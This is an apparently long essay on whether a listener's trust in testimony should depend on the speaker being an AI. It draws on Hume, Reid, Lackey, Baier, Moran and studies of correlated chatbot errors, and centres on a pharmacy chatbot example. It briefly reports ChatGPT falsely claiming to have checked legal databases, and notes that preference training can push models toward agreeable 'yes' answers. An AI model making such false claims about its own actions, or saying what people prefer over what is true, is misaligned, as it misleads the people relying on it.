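# Should a listener's trust depend on whether the speaker is an AI?

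## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

In philosophy, testimony is a speaker's telling someone that something is so, considered as a source of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for every occasion on which one person tells another something, not just for statements in court. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's football came from testimony, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a listener should believe it. They mostly had human speakers in mind, but many people now put their questions to software that answers in fluent sentences, and some of them do not realise they are talking to software.

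Suppose a woman who takes pills for high blood pressure is prescribed a new medicine. In the chat window on her pharmacy's website, she asks whether it is safe with her pills and gets the reply "Yes, at that dose." A pharmacist may have typed that. It may also have come from a chatbot, with a notice above the window that says so. Or it may have come from a chatbot that she takes for a pharmacist, because the window shows a first name and a photograph and nothing suggests otherwise. Suppose the reply is the same, and true, in all three cases. Should she believe it equally in each? And if a chatbot passed for a pharmacist, has anyone wronged her?

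Questions like hers are common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes, and 22% had used one to learn about treatments. Such a survey can count only people who knew they were using a chatbot, so it leaves out those who mistook one for a member of staff.

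### Believing what one is told

A belief can be true by luck. If the patient had tossed a coin to settle the matter, she might have been right, but her belief would not have been knowledge. Warrant is whatever makes a belief well enough founded to count as knowledge if it is true. Many philosophers use "justification" for much the same thing, though some distinguish the two. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its source. It removes the warrant unless the listener can answer it. If the leaflet in the box contains a warning against combining the two drugs, the patient has a defeater for "Yes, at that dose" until she learns, for example, that the warning concerns a higher dose.

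The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the listener has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts she ought to have given her evidence. A patient who gets a polished reply within a second, at three in the morning, may never wonder whether an AI wrote it, though perhaps she should. Correctly guessing that one did would affect her warrant only if a speaker's being an AI is a reason for doubt, and philosophers disagree about whether it is.

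The main dispute about testimony starts from two cases set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. In the first, a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. You believe her, and you are clearly entitled to. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing. You have no reason to doubt him, but you know nothing about his record. The dispute is over whether you are still entitled to believe what you are told.

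Reductionists answer that you are not, unless you can find an independent positive reason to think the stranger reliable. On the strict version, that reason must not ultimately rest on what other people have told you. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, who held that we rely on reports only because we have observed that they usually fit the facts. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Local reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, which is an easier task, since a friend can be an excellent guide to her own taste in music but a poor one to politics.

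Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, pointed out that children believe what adults say long before they could have checked it. He argued that if trust in testimony were inferred from experience, it would be weakest in childhood and grow with age, but the reverse is true.

Reductionists and non-reductionists each raise cases that are hard for the other side to explain. Against reductionism, non-reductionists point out that you may need Bill to confirm what Alice says, and then you need someone else to vouch for Bill. A three-year-old surely learns from her parents, though she has no record of how often they have been right. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, although she knows nothing about him. Reductionists reply that it seems foolish to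 believe an anonymous blogger just because you have no reason to doubt what he says. In a case invented by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but she also has no idea whether alien diaries are reliable, or even whether the marks mean what they seem to mean. Some philosophers have settled on mixed views, for example that the speaker must in fact be reliable but the listener needs only enough reason to make belief not irrational.

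If the patient believes that a pharmacist is answering, a local reductionist can say that she has good reasons for trust: pharmacists study for years, and this one works for a business she has used before. It is debatable how much of that she learned without relying on anyone's word. Her reasons for trusting a chatbot would be less obvious. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. The public seems to sense some of this. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, 80% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a doctor or other provider, and 56% were confident of doing so with AI chatbots. These figures measure respondents' confidence in their own judgement and are little evidence of how accurate either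 source is. Some psychological research suggests that people are poor at spotting false testimony from anyone.

Non-reductionism does not settle her case either. One defence of the view, which goes back to Reid, is that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. That claim is only about human beings, and a non-reductionist could extend the presumption to anything that produces intelligible statements or confine it to speakers who share the human disposition to tell the truth. The labelled chatbot would get the presumption under the first version but not the second.

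### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, trusting a source means believing it readily. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly and distinguish trust from reliance, which is expecting something to perform. Trust includes that expectation, but it also makes it possible for the other party to let down or betray the person who trusts.

The modern form of the distinction between trust and reliance comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are supposed to have told the time by his regular habits. If Kant had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. For Baier, reliance becomes trust when we depend on another's good will. After someone has poisoned goods on a shop's shelves, we may no longer trust the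 people around us, but we can still rely on the shop for food because we count on the guards and on the owner's fear of losing profits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* applies the contrast between trust and reliance to artefacts. An alarm clock that fails may disappoint its owner but does not betray her. On this view, the patient can trust a pharmacist but can only rely on a chatbot, however good it is, though she may still trust the people who built it or put it on the website.

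Philosophers have challenged both halves of this picture. Trust may not require good will, since a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any warmth. Later accounts replace good will with a commitment, or with a readiness to respond to the fact that someone is counting on you. These accounts still reserve trust for agents, but Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a second form of trust, in which we rely on something and put the question of its reliability out of mind. Climbers trust a rope in this sense, and walkers the ground, and they speak of betrayal when it gives way, as people do when their memory fails. Nguyen argues that we build such things into our own thinking and acting, so their failure is more than an ordinary disappointment, though he does not claim that a rope deserves moral blame. A patient who has stopped double-checking her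 chatbot trusts it in Nguyen's sense, whether or not she trusts it in Baier's.

Baier also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties' becoming aware of it, and that the trusted party should have had some chance to accept it or to warn the other off. A pharmacist who reads a patient's question knows that she is depending on him, and can reply that she had better ask her doctor. When a hidden chatbot answers in his place, perhaps no person knows that she has placed any trust at all. The software can still produce the sentence "ask your doctor", but it is harder to say whether that amounts to declining the patient's trust.

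### How a chat model produces a sentence

A chat model builds its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A company first trains a large neural network on a huge amount of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to whatever comes next in a passage. At that stage the network will continue a drug leaflet as readily as a forum argument. The company then trains it further on answers that people, or other models standing in for them, preferred to the alternatives, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. This pushes the network towards the replies of a helpful assistant. The training on preferences rewards what raters prefer, which is often but not always the true answer. The same company or a different one then deploys the model. It writes standing instructions, picks a name and a tone, perhaps connects a drug database, and decides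 what notice users will see. When the patient's question arrives, the software runs it through the network with those instructions, selects a next word from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until "Yes, at that dose." is complete. No person chose those words, though people's choices in training and deployment made them likely.

### Four properties of a speaker

In this report, an AI speaker is a system of this sort, whose words reach a listener without a person choosing them. The term leaves open whether the system asserts anything. A source label is a notice to the listener of whether a message came from a person or an AI. Undisclosed AI speech occurs when there is no source label and the listener reasonably takes an AI speaker's words to come from a person.

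When the patient learns that the pharmacist was a chatbot, several of the patient's beliefs about the speaker change at once. These changes are easy to confuse in arguments about AI testimony, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

A speaker's kind is the sort of thing it is, a human being or a piece of software. Listeners infer a good deal from it. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* opens with the assumption that a doctor has touched a body before, which is so basic that patients hardly notice making it.

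A speaker's reliability is how often their statements on a given kind of question, under given conditions, are true. It varies with the subject. A speaker who is nearly always right about common pairs of drugs may often be wrong about rare ones, so an overall score can mislead a patient about the particular answer she received.

Sincerity is saying what one believes or, on some accounts, what one is prepared to answer for. People can be insincere, and the philosopher Paul Faulkner argues that listeners should therefore demand more of testimony than of perception, since the objects we look at cannot lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some testifiers might be unable to deceive, and gives the example, hypothetical at the time, of a reliable robot without freedom.

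Speakers are accountable when others can challenge, blame or penalise them for what they said. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice, for example, may lose her licence. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that nobody can hold a machine to account for its outputs in this way. Someone else, such as the pharmacy or the developer, might still answer for them. Accountability matters especially on the assurance view, which holds that telling someone something gives them a special reason to believe it because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth.

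The four can vary independently, even among humans. A careless pharmacist may believe everything she says and be accountable to a regulator for it, yet still be wrong too often. A retired pharmacist who posts under a pseudonym may be careful and honest, though nobody could hold him to account. Another may know the right answer but give the wrong one because a manufacturer pays her to. Two companies might run chatbots on the same model, with one accepting liability for its chatbot's mistakes and the other disclaiming it.

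So comparing a pharmacist with a chatbot shows little about whether being an AI matters in itself. If the patient should believe the chatbot less, the reason may be that it makes more mistakes, in which case she should be just as doubtful of a person who makes as many. A better comparison keeps their other properties as similar as possible, for example by making the chatbot exactly as accurate as the pharmacist and the pharmacy equally liable for both. Sincerity is the hardest property to match, because it is unclear what it would take for a chatbot to be sincere.

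### Warrant and wronging

We can ask whether the fact that the speaker is an AI changes the warrant for the patient's belief, and whether hiding that fact wrongs her.

Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Someone could hold that an accurate chatbot gives her as much warrant as an accurate pharmacist, and still object to the false name and photograph. Someone else could think that software gives her less warrant, but have no objection to a pharmacy that clearly labels its chatbot and leaves her to judge. When the chatbot is labelled, the question of warrant is almost the only one left.

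The question about wronging also requires distinguishing wronging from harming. Harming a person means leaving her worse off, whereas wronging her means treating her in a way that gives her a legitimate complaint. It is possible to wrong someone without harming her. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well, and the parents may come to like the colour, but he has taken charge of something they never entrusted to him. She also imagines a stranger who seizes a woman from behind among library shelves, frightening but not injuring her, and explains that it was for her own good. Most people would think the woman still had a legitimate complaint.

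In a piece on ChatGPT in The Conversation, the writer imagines being told that it is raining by someone who turns out to have guessed correctly. The writer would feel let down even though the resulting belief was true, because the speaker had vouched for the claim without any grounds for it.

The patient with the hidden chatbot is in a similar position, at least on the surface. The answer was true, she took both medicines, and she is well, so any complaint she has cannot be that the advice hurt her. Many people evidently care about being told. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 72% of American adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them about using AI in their care. That figure covers every use of AI by a provider, from reading scans to drafting letters, and a widespread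 wish to know something does not by itself show that withholding it is wrong. Some respondents may worry only about mistakes, and proof that the chatbot is accurate ought to satisfy them, but others might still mind not being told.

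## Arguments that only reliability counts

On one simple view, the patient should trust an answer like "Yes, at that dose" according to how often such answers from similar sources are true. Whether a pharmacist or a chatbot gave the answer matters only because it helps her estimate that rate. Sincerity and accountability matter for the same reason. Liars tend to say false things, and a pharmacist who could lose her licence has a motive to look things up. Once the patient knows how reliable the speaker is, these facts give her no further reason to trust or doubt the answer.

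On this view, a listener should trust an AI over a person when the AI is more reliable. Mallory (2023) remarks in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we might do better to trust the outputs of some bots than the testimony of other people, since those bots draw on large datasets or on websites like Wikipedia. If that is true of questions about medication, a patient who discounts an answer because a machine wrote it ends up with a less accurate belief.

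### Hume, Reid and chatbots

Hume's appeal to experience leads almost directly to the view that only reliability counts. The witnesses he had in mind were all people. If someone who follows him learns that a speaker is a chatbot, her evidence about people may not apply. She needs evidence about chatbots, and if it is as good as her evidence about people, she should believe chatbots just as readily.

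A global reductionist wants evidence that testimony in general is reliable. She can leave chatbots out of the generalisation, but then a lifetime of mostly true reports from people gives her no reason to believe a chatbot. If she includes them, she is generalising over a very mixed group. Magnus points out that even if ChatGPT were reliable to some known degree, we could not infer anything about Gemini, and that engineers may change either one between conversations.

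Local reductionism suits chatbots better, because it asks only about this speaker on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, one of its main defenders, says that a listener should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If the best explanation is that the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject, the listener may believe her. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that listeners cannot draw this conclusion about a language model, even if the model is sincere and competent. They cannot see its face or hear its tone of voice, and it has no obvious motive to lie or to be honest. It also answers whatever people ask, whereas a friend who sometimes keeps quiet because she doesn't know is more believable when she speaks.

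The point about faces and voices is weak here, since the patient could not see or hear a pharmacist in the chat window either. The point about keeping quiet is better, but it depends on how a particular system behaves, and a company can train a chatbot to decline questions. A listener who has checked a chatbot's earlier answers can also attribute a new answer to the chatbot's competence, without deciding whether the chatbot is sincere.

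DuVall accepts that a model could be a credible expert within a field, because it could meet eight of eleven criteria for expertise, including a track record and consistency. DuVall finds it puzzling that the same model should fail as an ordinary testifier. This is less puzzling if only reliability counts, because people may have tested the model thoroughly in one field, such as pharmacology, and hardly at all in others.

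Non-reductionists allow belief without any such evidence, so for them the question is whether the presumption of trust covers machines. Reid bases his defence on people's natural honesty and trust and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, on some sense of when to distrust a speaker. One could argue that training gives a chatbot a tendency to produce true answers, much as nature gave people a tendency to tell the truth. But we can only find out whether the training succeeded by checking the answers, which is the kind of evidence reductionists ask for. Our sense of when to distrust someone also developed among human speakers, so it may miss a chatbot's mistakes.

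Other versions of non-reductionism do not mention human nature. Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* discusses Tyler Burge's principle that a listener may accept any claim she understands if it is presented to her as true and she has no stronger reason to reject it. "Yes, at that dose" is equally intelligible from either speaker. If a chatbot's output counts as presented as true, Burge's principle allows the patient to accept the answer unless the patient has a stronger reason to reject it.

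Lackey's example of a notebook written by aliens is the closest thing to a chatbot in the older literature, since it offers fluent English from a source the reader knows nothing about. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook. The aliens may normally deceive one another, their language may look like English but use "not" to affirm things, or what looks like a diary may be science fiction. Non-reductionism seems to permit belief here, so she concludes that non-reductionism is false.

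Perrine replies that a non-reductionist can agree that the finder doesn't know. Adults have learned many ways in which reports can go wrong. With human speakers, they can dismiss the stranger ones because experience has taught them that these are very rare. The finder has no experience of aliens, so he ought to be in doubt, and that doubt is a defeater. Perrine thinks a four-year-old who found the same notebook could know what it reported, because the child would not have learned how testimony goes wrong.

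Lackey's worry about the meaning of "not" doesn't apply to a chatbot that learned English from people, because it uses the word as they do. The worry about science fiction is more serious, because the same network can write a drug leaflet or a short story, and Magnus complains that a chatbot cannot distinguish a conjecture from an assertion. On Perrine's account, someone using a chatbot for the first time a few years ago should have doubted it, much as the finder should doubt the notebook. That reason for doubt comes from inexperience, though, and it fades as people learn how, and how often, chatbots go wrong.

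Perrine also imagines a finder who never saw the alien and takes the notebook for a person's diary. Perrine thinks this finder does know what the diary reports. A patient who mistakes the chatbot for a pharmacist is in a similar position, so her mistake might preserve a belief that an accurate label would have undermined. This result is odd but perhaps not absurd, since defeaters depend on what the listener has reason to think. The result is harder to accept if she dismisses her doubts because of what she knows about pharmacists. None of that is true of the chatbot, and many philosophers deny that a belief can be knowledge when it rests on a false assumption.

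### How far to believe an answer

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the reliability view precise. Let p be the claim that the new medicine is safe with the patient's pills, and let the prior be the probability she gives to p before she hears the answer. Let h be the chance that the speaker says p when p is true, and f the chance that the speaker says p when it is false. After hearing p, she should believe it to the degree

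h × prior / (h × prior + f × (1 − prior)).

The formula has no term for what sort of thing the speaker is. Here are the results for four invented speakers:

| Speaker | h | f | Belief if the prior is 0.5 | Belief if the prior is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Better chatbot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Worse chatbot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot that tends to say yes | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

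Suppose the patient's prior is 0.5. If she assumes that she is talking to the person, she will believe the answer to degree 0.8. Hiding a chatbot from her therefore makes her too credulous if it is the worse one and too cautious if it is the better one. If she thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the person or the worse chatbot, she should believe the answer to degree 0.7.

The chatbot that tends to say yes shows why she needs both h and f. It approves 95% of the safe combinations but also 60% of the dangerous ones, so its "yes" is only slightly better evidence of safety than the worse chatbot's. A company could easily push a model toward saying yes by training it on the answers people prefer.

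If the patient already knows h and f for questions like hers, then learning that the speaker is an AI should not change her belief. She will rarely know them exactly, but even a short track record can outweigh a strong suspicion. Suppose she starts out thinking she is four times as likely to have the worse chatbot as the better one. She checks ten of its earlier answers against the leaflets and finds nine right. The better chatbot is about 9.6 times as likely as the worse one to get that score, so the odds become 2.4 to 1 in its favour. If she checked twenty and found eighteen right, the odds would be about 23 to 1.

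This assumes that her new question resembles the ones she checked, and knowing what the speaker is and how it works can still help her judge whether it does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." One is a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and standards that can expose a mistake. The other is a system with access only to text, which produces the number because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but the laboratory test supports it better because a new error can be detected and change the result.

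A chatbot that looks up each pair of drugs in a current database should stay accurate when a regulator issues a new warning. The same model without the database may keep repeating the old advice, even if the two had identical records before the warning. A patient would therefore learn more about a chatbot's reliability from knowing what it consults before answering than from knowing that it is an AI.

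### Second opinions

Mistakes about whether a speaker is an AI can do more damage when a patient seeks second and third opinions. She might use the pharmacy's chat window, then her insurer's website, then a patients' forum, and think she has consulted three people.

If a speaker with h of 0.8 and f of 0.2 says that p, the listener's odds on p are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. If she starts from even odds and three such speakers say that p, each erring independently of the others, her odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. If the three are copies of one model that always err together, the second and third answers add nothing, and her odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If she thinks there is even one chance in ten that all three answers came from the same model, her odds fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

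Using three different models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

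Those models are old, but recent tests have found much the same. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N voters with a correlation of ρ between each pair are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on estimation questions. By this formula, thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that figure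 above 1/0.591, or about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for models that judge other models' work, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families of models carried about as much information as two independent ones.

Some of these shared errors might be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. The study of estimation questions flagged 5.5% of its questions as having possible mistakes in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key do not explain most of the agreement in that study.

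Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling* points out that if the wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one can win a vote even when fewer than half the voters find it. This is little help to the patient, whose yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

People's errors can be linked too. Three pharmacists who use the same out-of-date handbook are not independent informants, and neither are two who put the question to the same chatbot. So the patient needs to know whether her informants share a source. Learning that all three are AIs is some evidence that they do, but a label with the model's name would be more useful than the label "AI" alone.

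### Speakers who do not believe what they say

Some philosophers deny that reliability is enough, because they hold that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it. On this view, if chatbots have no beliefs, they have no knowledge to pass on, and nobody could learn from their testimony, however accurate it was. Lackey proposed several counterexamples to this requirement.

In the best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, a teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, but her religious faith prevents her from believing them. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. In another case, an eye doctor warns Persia that his drops will make her eyesight unreliable for three hours. He is wrong, but she has no reason to doubt him. She ignores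 the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. The warning gives Persia a reason to doubt what she saw, so she doesn't know there was a badger. Fred never heard the warning, and Lackey thinks he does know.

Lackey concludes that listeners learn from what speakers say rather than from what they believe. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls this the statement view. It removes one obstacle to learning from machines, but Lackey's cases do not all apply equally well to them. Persia believes what she says and her eyesight is normal, so she is a poor model for a speaker with no beliefs. Stella is a closer match, but critics of her case reply that someone earlier in the chain, such as the textbook's author, knew about evolution and that Stella only relays this knowledge. The same could be said of a chatbot that repeats a leaflet. But a chatbot may also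 answer correctly about two drugs that no text has discussed together, by generalising from similar drugs. If the patient can gain knowledge from that answer, the knowledge did not come from anyone who already had it, and Stella's case does not establish that this is possible.

A third character, Bertha, comes closer. After a brain injury, she misperceives animals and also lies about them, consistently enough that the two faults cancel out. When she says she saw a deer, there was a deer, although she doesn't believe there was. In a post on the blog *sotto voce*, rodney argues that AI may fall short even of Bertha. She would not have reported a deer if there had been none, whereas a model that diagnoses a bug in line 47 of a program sounds equally confident whether or not the bug is there.

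This argument conflates the tone of the diagnosis with its content. A confident tone that never varies is a real problem for listeners, who lose a cue they use with people. But Bertha's deer corresponds to the content of the diagnosis. Moving the bug from line 47 to line 52 and asking again would show whether the model still names line 47. The result will differ between models and between kinds of program, so it cannot settle whether machines in general are like Bertha.

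Lackey herself does not think a reliable speaker is enough. In one of her examples, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, so he does not gain knowledge even when Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Similarly, a patient who would believe anything a chatbot said does not gain knowledge from its replies, however good the chatbot is. Lackey also requires suitable surroundings. If a visitor asks a stranger which city he is in and happens to pick the only honest person there, he does not know the answer, because he got the truth by luck.

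DuVall argues that chatbots fail this requirement because researchers have repeatedly found language models unreliable on a wide range of topics. That may be a fair objection to picking a health app at random, but it is less convincing against a pharmacy that uses one system for one subject and has tested it on that subject. The system's errors about football or case law are not part of the patient's surroundings in any sense that matters to her.

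### Judging a chatbot from outside

The reliability view is little use to a listener who cannot tell how reliable her source is. Magnus argues that chatbots leave us roughly in that position, and describes five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they find online.

Listeners may look for an authoritative source. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one because it models only what people say, not the world they are talking about, and so cannot care whether its sentences are true. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it had no way to do.

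People also judge by style. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can acquire the style without the physics. People can also rule out absurd answers by checking whether a claim is plausible. Magnus thinks that when the speaker is a chatbot, passing this check gives no positive reason to believe a claim, since a plausible sentence may be only a guess.

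Another method is to test a source on things one already knows and then trust it a little further. Magnus tried this with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. ChatGPT could explain a related and much-discussed argument quite well, but its answers about the thesis itself were often terrible. One answer said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. It would be a coincidence if an ordinary source's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did, but Magnus thinks this can easily happen with chatbots. Finally, people compare several sources, but Magnus says that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

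The results on correlated errors support that last claim, and the warning about style matters more as chatbots write better. The argument about authority has held up less well. Magnus's examples come from a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up, whereas DuVall describes a later model, GPT-5.2, that searches the web for recent events and links to what it finds, which gives the listener something to check. A system can also give reliable answers without caring whether they are true, just as a thermometer can give accurate readings without caring about the temperature.

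Testing a source is still difficult, but that is a reason to test narrowly. If a chatbot's success on common pairs of drugs is weak evidence of its success on rare ones, someone should test it on rare ones. Magnus claims only that anyone who trusts a chatbot should be able to explain clearly why, and does not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust one. A local reductionist would ask for much the same explanation.

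*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) suggests that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a model, like the analogies scientists use. We could then apply familiar advice about choosing between experts to chatbots without first deciding whether chatbots have intentions. But the analogy may also lead us to expect human patterns that don't hold for chatbots, such as the link between sounding like a physicist and knowing some physics.

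Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, doubts that reliability is the right standard for a source of advice. A climber who must get down before dark may have to rely on an old rope without much confidence that it will hold. She uses the rope to carry out a plan she already has, but it gives her no reason to act, whereas a friend's advice does. Löschke proposes judging chatbots by their credibility as expert advisers. Credibility requires less than trustworthiness, which on most accounts includes goodwill and might involve a concern for the listener's whole life.

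The example threatens the reliability view less than it appears to. The climber relies on the rope because she has no alternative, and has little evidence that it is reliable. If she had watched it hold a hundred climbers, she would have a good reason to believe it would hold her. Similarly, a patient with good evidence that a chatbot is right about drugs has a reason to believe its answer, whatever else she might want from an adviser.

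Similarly, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, hold that users should trust a model only as far as it deserves. They think this will be hard because users cannot see how the model works and, since conversation with it flows so easily, stop noticing it. If so, someone other than the user may have to check how far the model deserves trust.

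Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want trust to rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and openness to being proved wrong, with technical systems that record where information came from. They say an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. They work at Google, which sells such systems, and their paper does not test the proposal. Still, the proposal is a good reply to Magnus, because an institution can test one version of a chatbot on thousands of questions and retest it after every update, which a single listener cannot do.

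A pharmacy could publish how often its chatbot approves safe drug combinations and how often it approves dangerous ones, which would give the patient estimates of h and f. She would have to take the pharmacy's or a testing laboratory's word for these figures, and a strict reductionist wants reasons that do not ultimately rest on anyone's word. But most of what she knows about how pharmacists are trained also rests on other people's word.

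## Arguments that someone must stand behind the words

A patient who believes a chatbot because of its published error rates relies on it much as she relies on her bathroom scales. Several philosophers think that believing a person is different in kind. When a pharmacist answers her question about a dose, he gives her his word, which they consider a reason to believe him beyond any evidence that pharmacists are usually right. If they are correct, a chatbot could be as accurate as the pharmacist and still not give her that additional reason.

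Angus Ross made an early case for this in *Why Do We Believe What We Are Told?* (1986), and Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) developed it into the assurance view. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, reduces the view to two claims, that assuring people of things is an important part of how we talk to each other, and that an assurance supplies its own kind of warrant, which is sometimes enough for knowledge. Critics mostly accept the first claim and dispute the second.

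### Taking someone's word

Moran's argument rests on the difference between believing a statement and believing the speaker. If a man croaks that he has lost his voice, his friends will believe the statement, but only because they hear the croak. They aren't taking his word for it, since a croaked remark about the weather would have convinced them just as well. When the patient takes the pharmacist's word, she believes the answer because he told her.

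Moran argues that telling someone something does more than give her evidence. A footprint or a cigarette end is useful to a detective because nobody left it for her to find. If she learns that someone planted it to make her believe something, she discounts it. Speakers nearly always mean to influence what we believe, so if their words were only clues to what they think, we ought to consider the words tainted and prefer to study what people do when they have no audience. But we don't. Moran's explanation is that we value a deliberate assurance because the speaker openly and freely takes responsibility for its truth, which gives us a right to complain if it turns out false.

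This comparison proves less than Moran wants, because the value of planted evidence depends on why someone planted it. Walkers build cairns so that strangers will believe the path goes that way, and a stranger who knows this has no reason to trust the cairns less. A speaker's words might likewise be evidence, deliberately provided to help the listener, so assurance theorists still have to explain what taking responsibility adds.

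Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that to tell someone something is to invite their trust. In the paper's example, a man obviously needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. He has no doubts about her watch, yet he does not think she has given him any reason to believe that it is noon. She is entitled to feel slighted because he has turned down her invitation to trust her. She would have no such grievance if he had only overheard her telling someone else. On Hinchman's definition, she sincerely tells him that it is noon if he recognises that, in asserting it, she intends this recognition to give him access to a provisional entitlement to believe it. He acquires the entitlement by understanding what she is doing and trusting her, and does not need to collect evidence about her first.

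Speakers can also withhold the invitation to trust them. Hinchman imagines Stephen, who wants Anna to see that she was cruel to her mother but dreads the row that telling her would cause. He instead muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. This gives Anna evidence of what he thinks but doesn't entitle her to make him defend it. Another speaker might state a fact, add "don't take my word for it" and name a book to check. For Hinchman, that speaker asserts the fact without telling it to anyone. A notice above the pharmacy's chat window asking patients to confirm every answer with their doctor would arguably have the same effect, even if a human pharmacist wrote the answers.

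Paul Faulkner reaches a similar position from a more suspicious starting point. Speakers want influence and listeners want information, and nothing guarantees that these aims coincide, so a listener needs a particular reason to believe any particular piece of testimony, which trust can provide. Hinchman, in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, distinguishes trust from plain reliance. A person who trusts a speaker relies on the speaker's attitude to being relied on, which an eavesdropper does not do. The patient trusts the pharmacist in this sense if she counts on her dependence on him to motivate him to take care. Faulkner argues in *Testimony and Trust* that, among theories of testimony, trust matters only to the assurance view.

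### Passing the buck

Suppose the patient's sister doubts that the two medicines are safe together. The patient can answer that the pharmacist said so, and that her sister should take it up with him. Philosophers call this epistemic buck-passing. As Nickel explains, assurance theorists use it to support both of their claims. People do hold a speaker responsible for what he has told them, and this responsibility is epistemic, because they expect him to produce the justification. If he got the information from someone else, he may pass the challenge on to that person.

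Benjamin McMyler builds his theory around buck-passing. He argues that if the pharmacist's words were only evidence, the patient would have had to weigh them herself and would now have to defend her own conclusion. She can send her sister to the pharmacist because the pharmacist gave her a different kind of reason, which McMyler calls second-personal, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term. Such a reason exists only because one person gives it to another, who recognises the giver's authority to do so. Orders are the standard example.

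I think most reductionists would say the argument is too hasty, since someone who has read a barometer can also refer a doubter to it.

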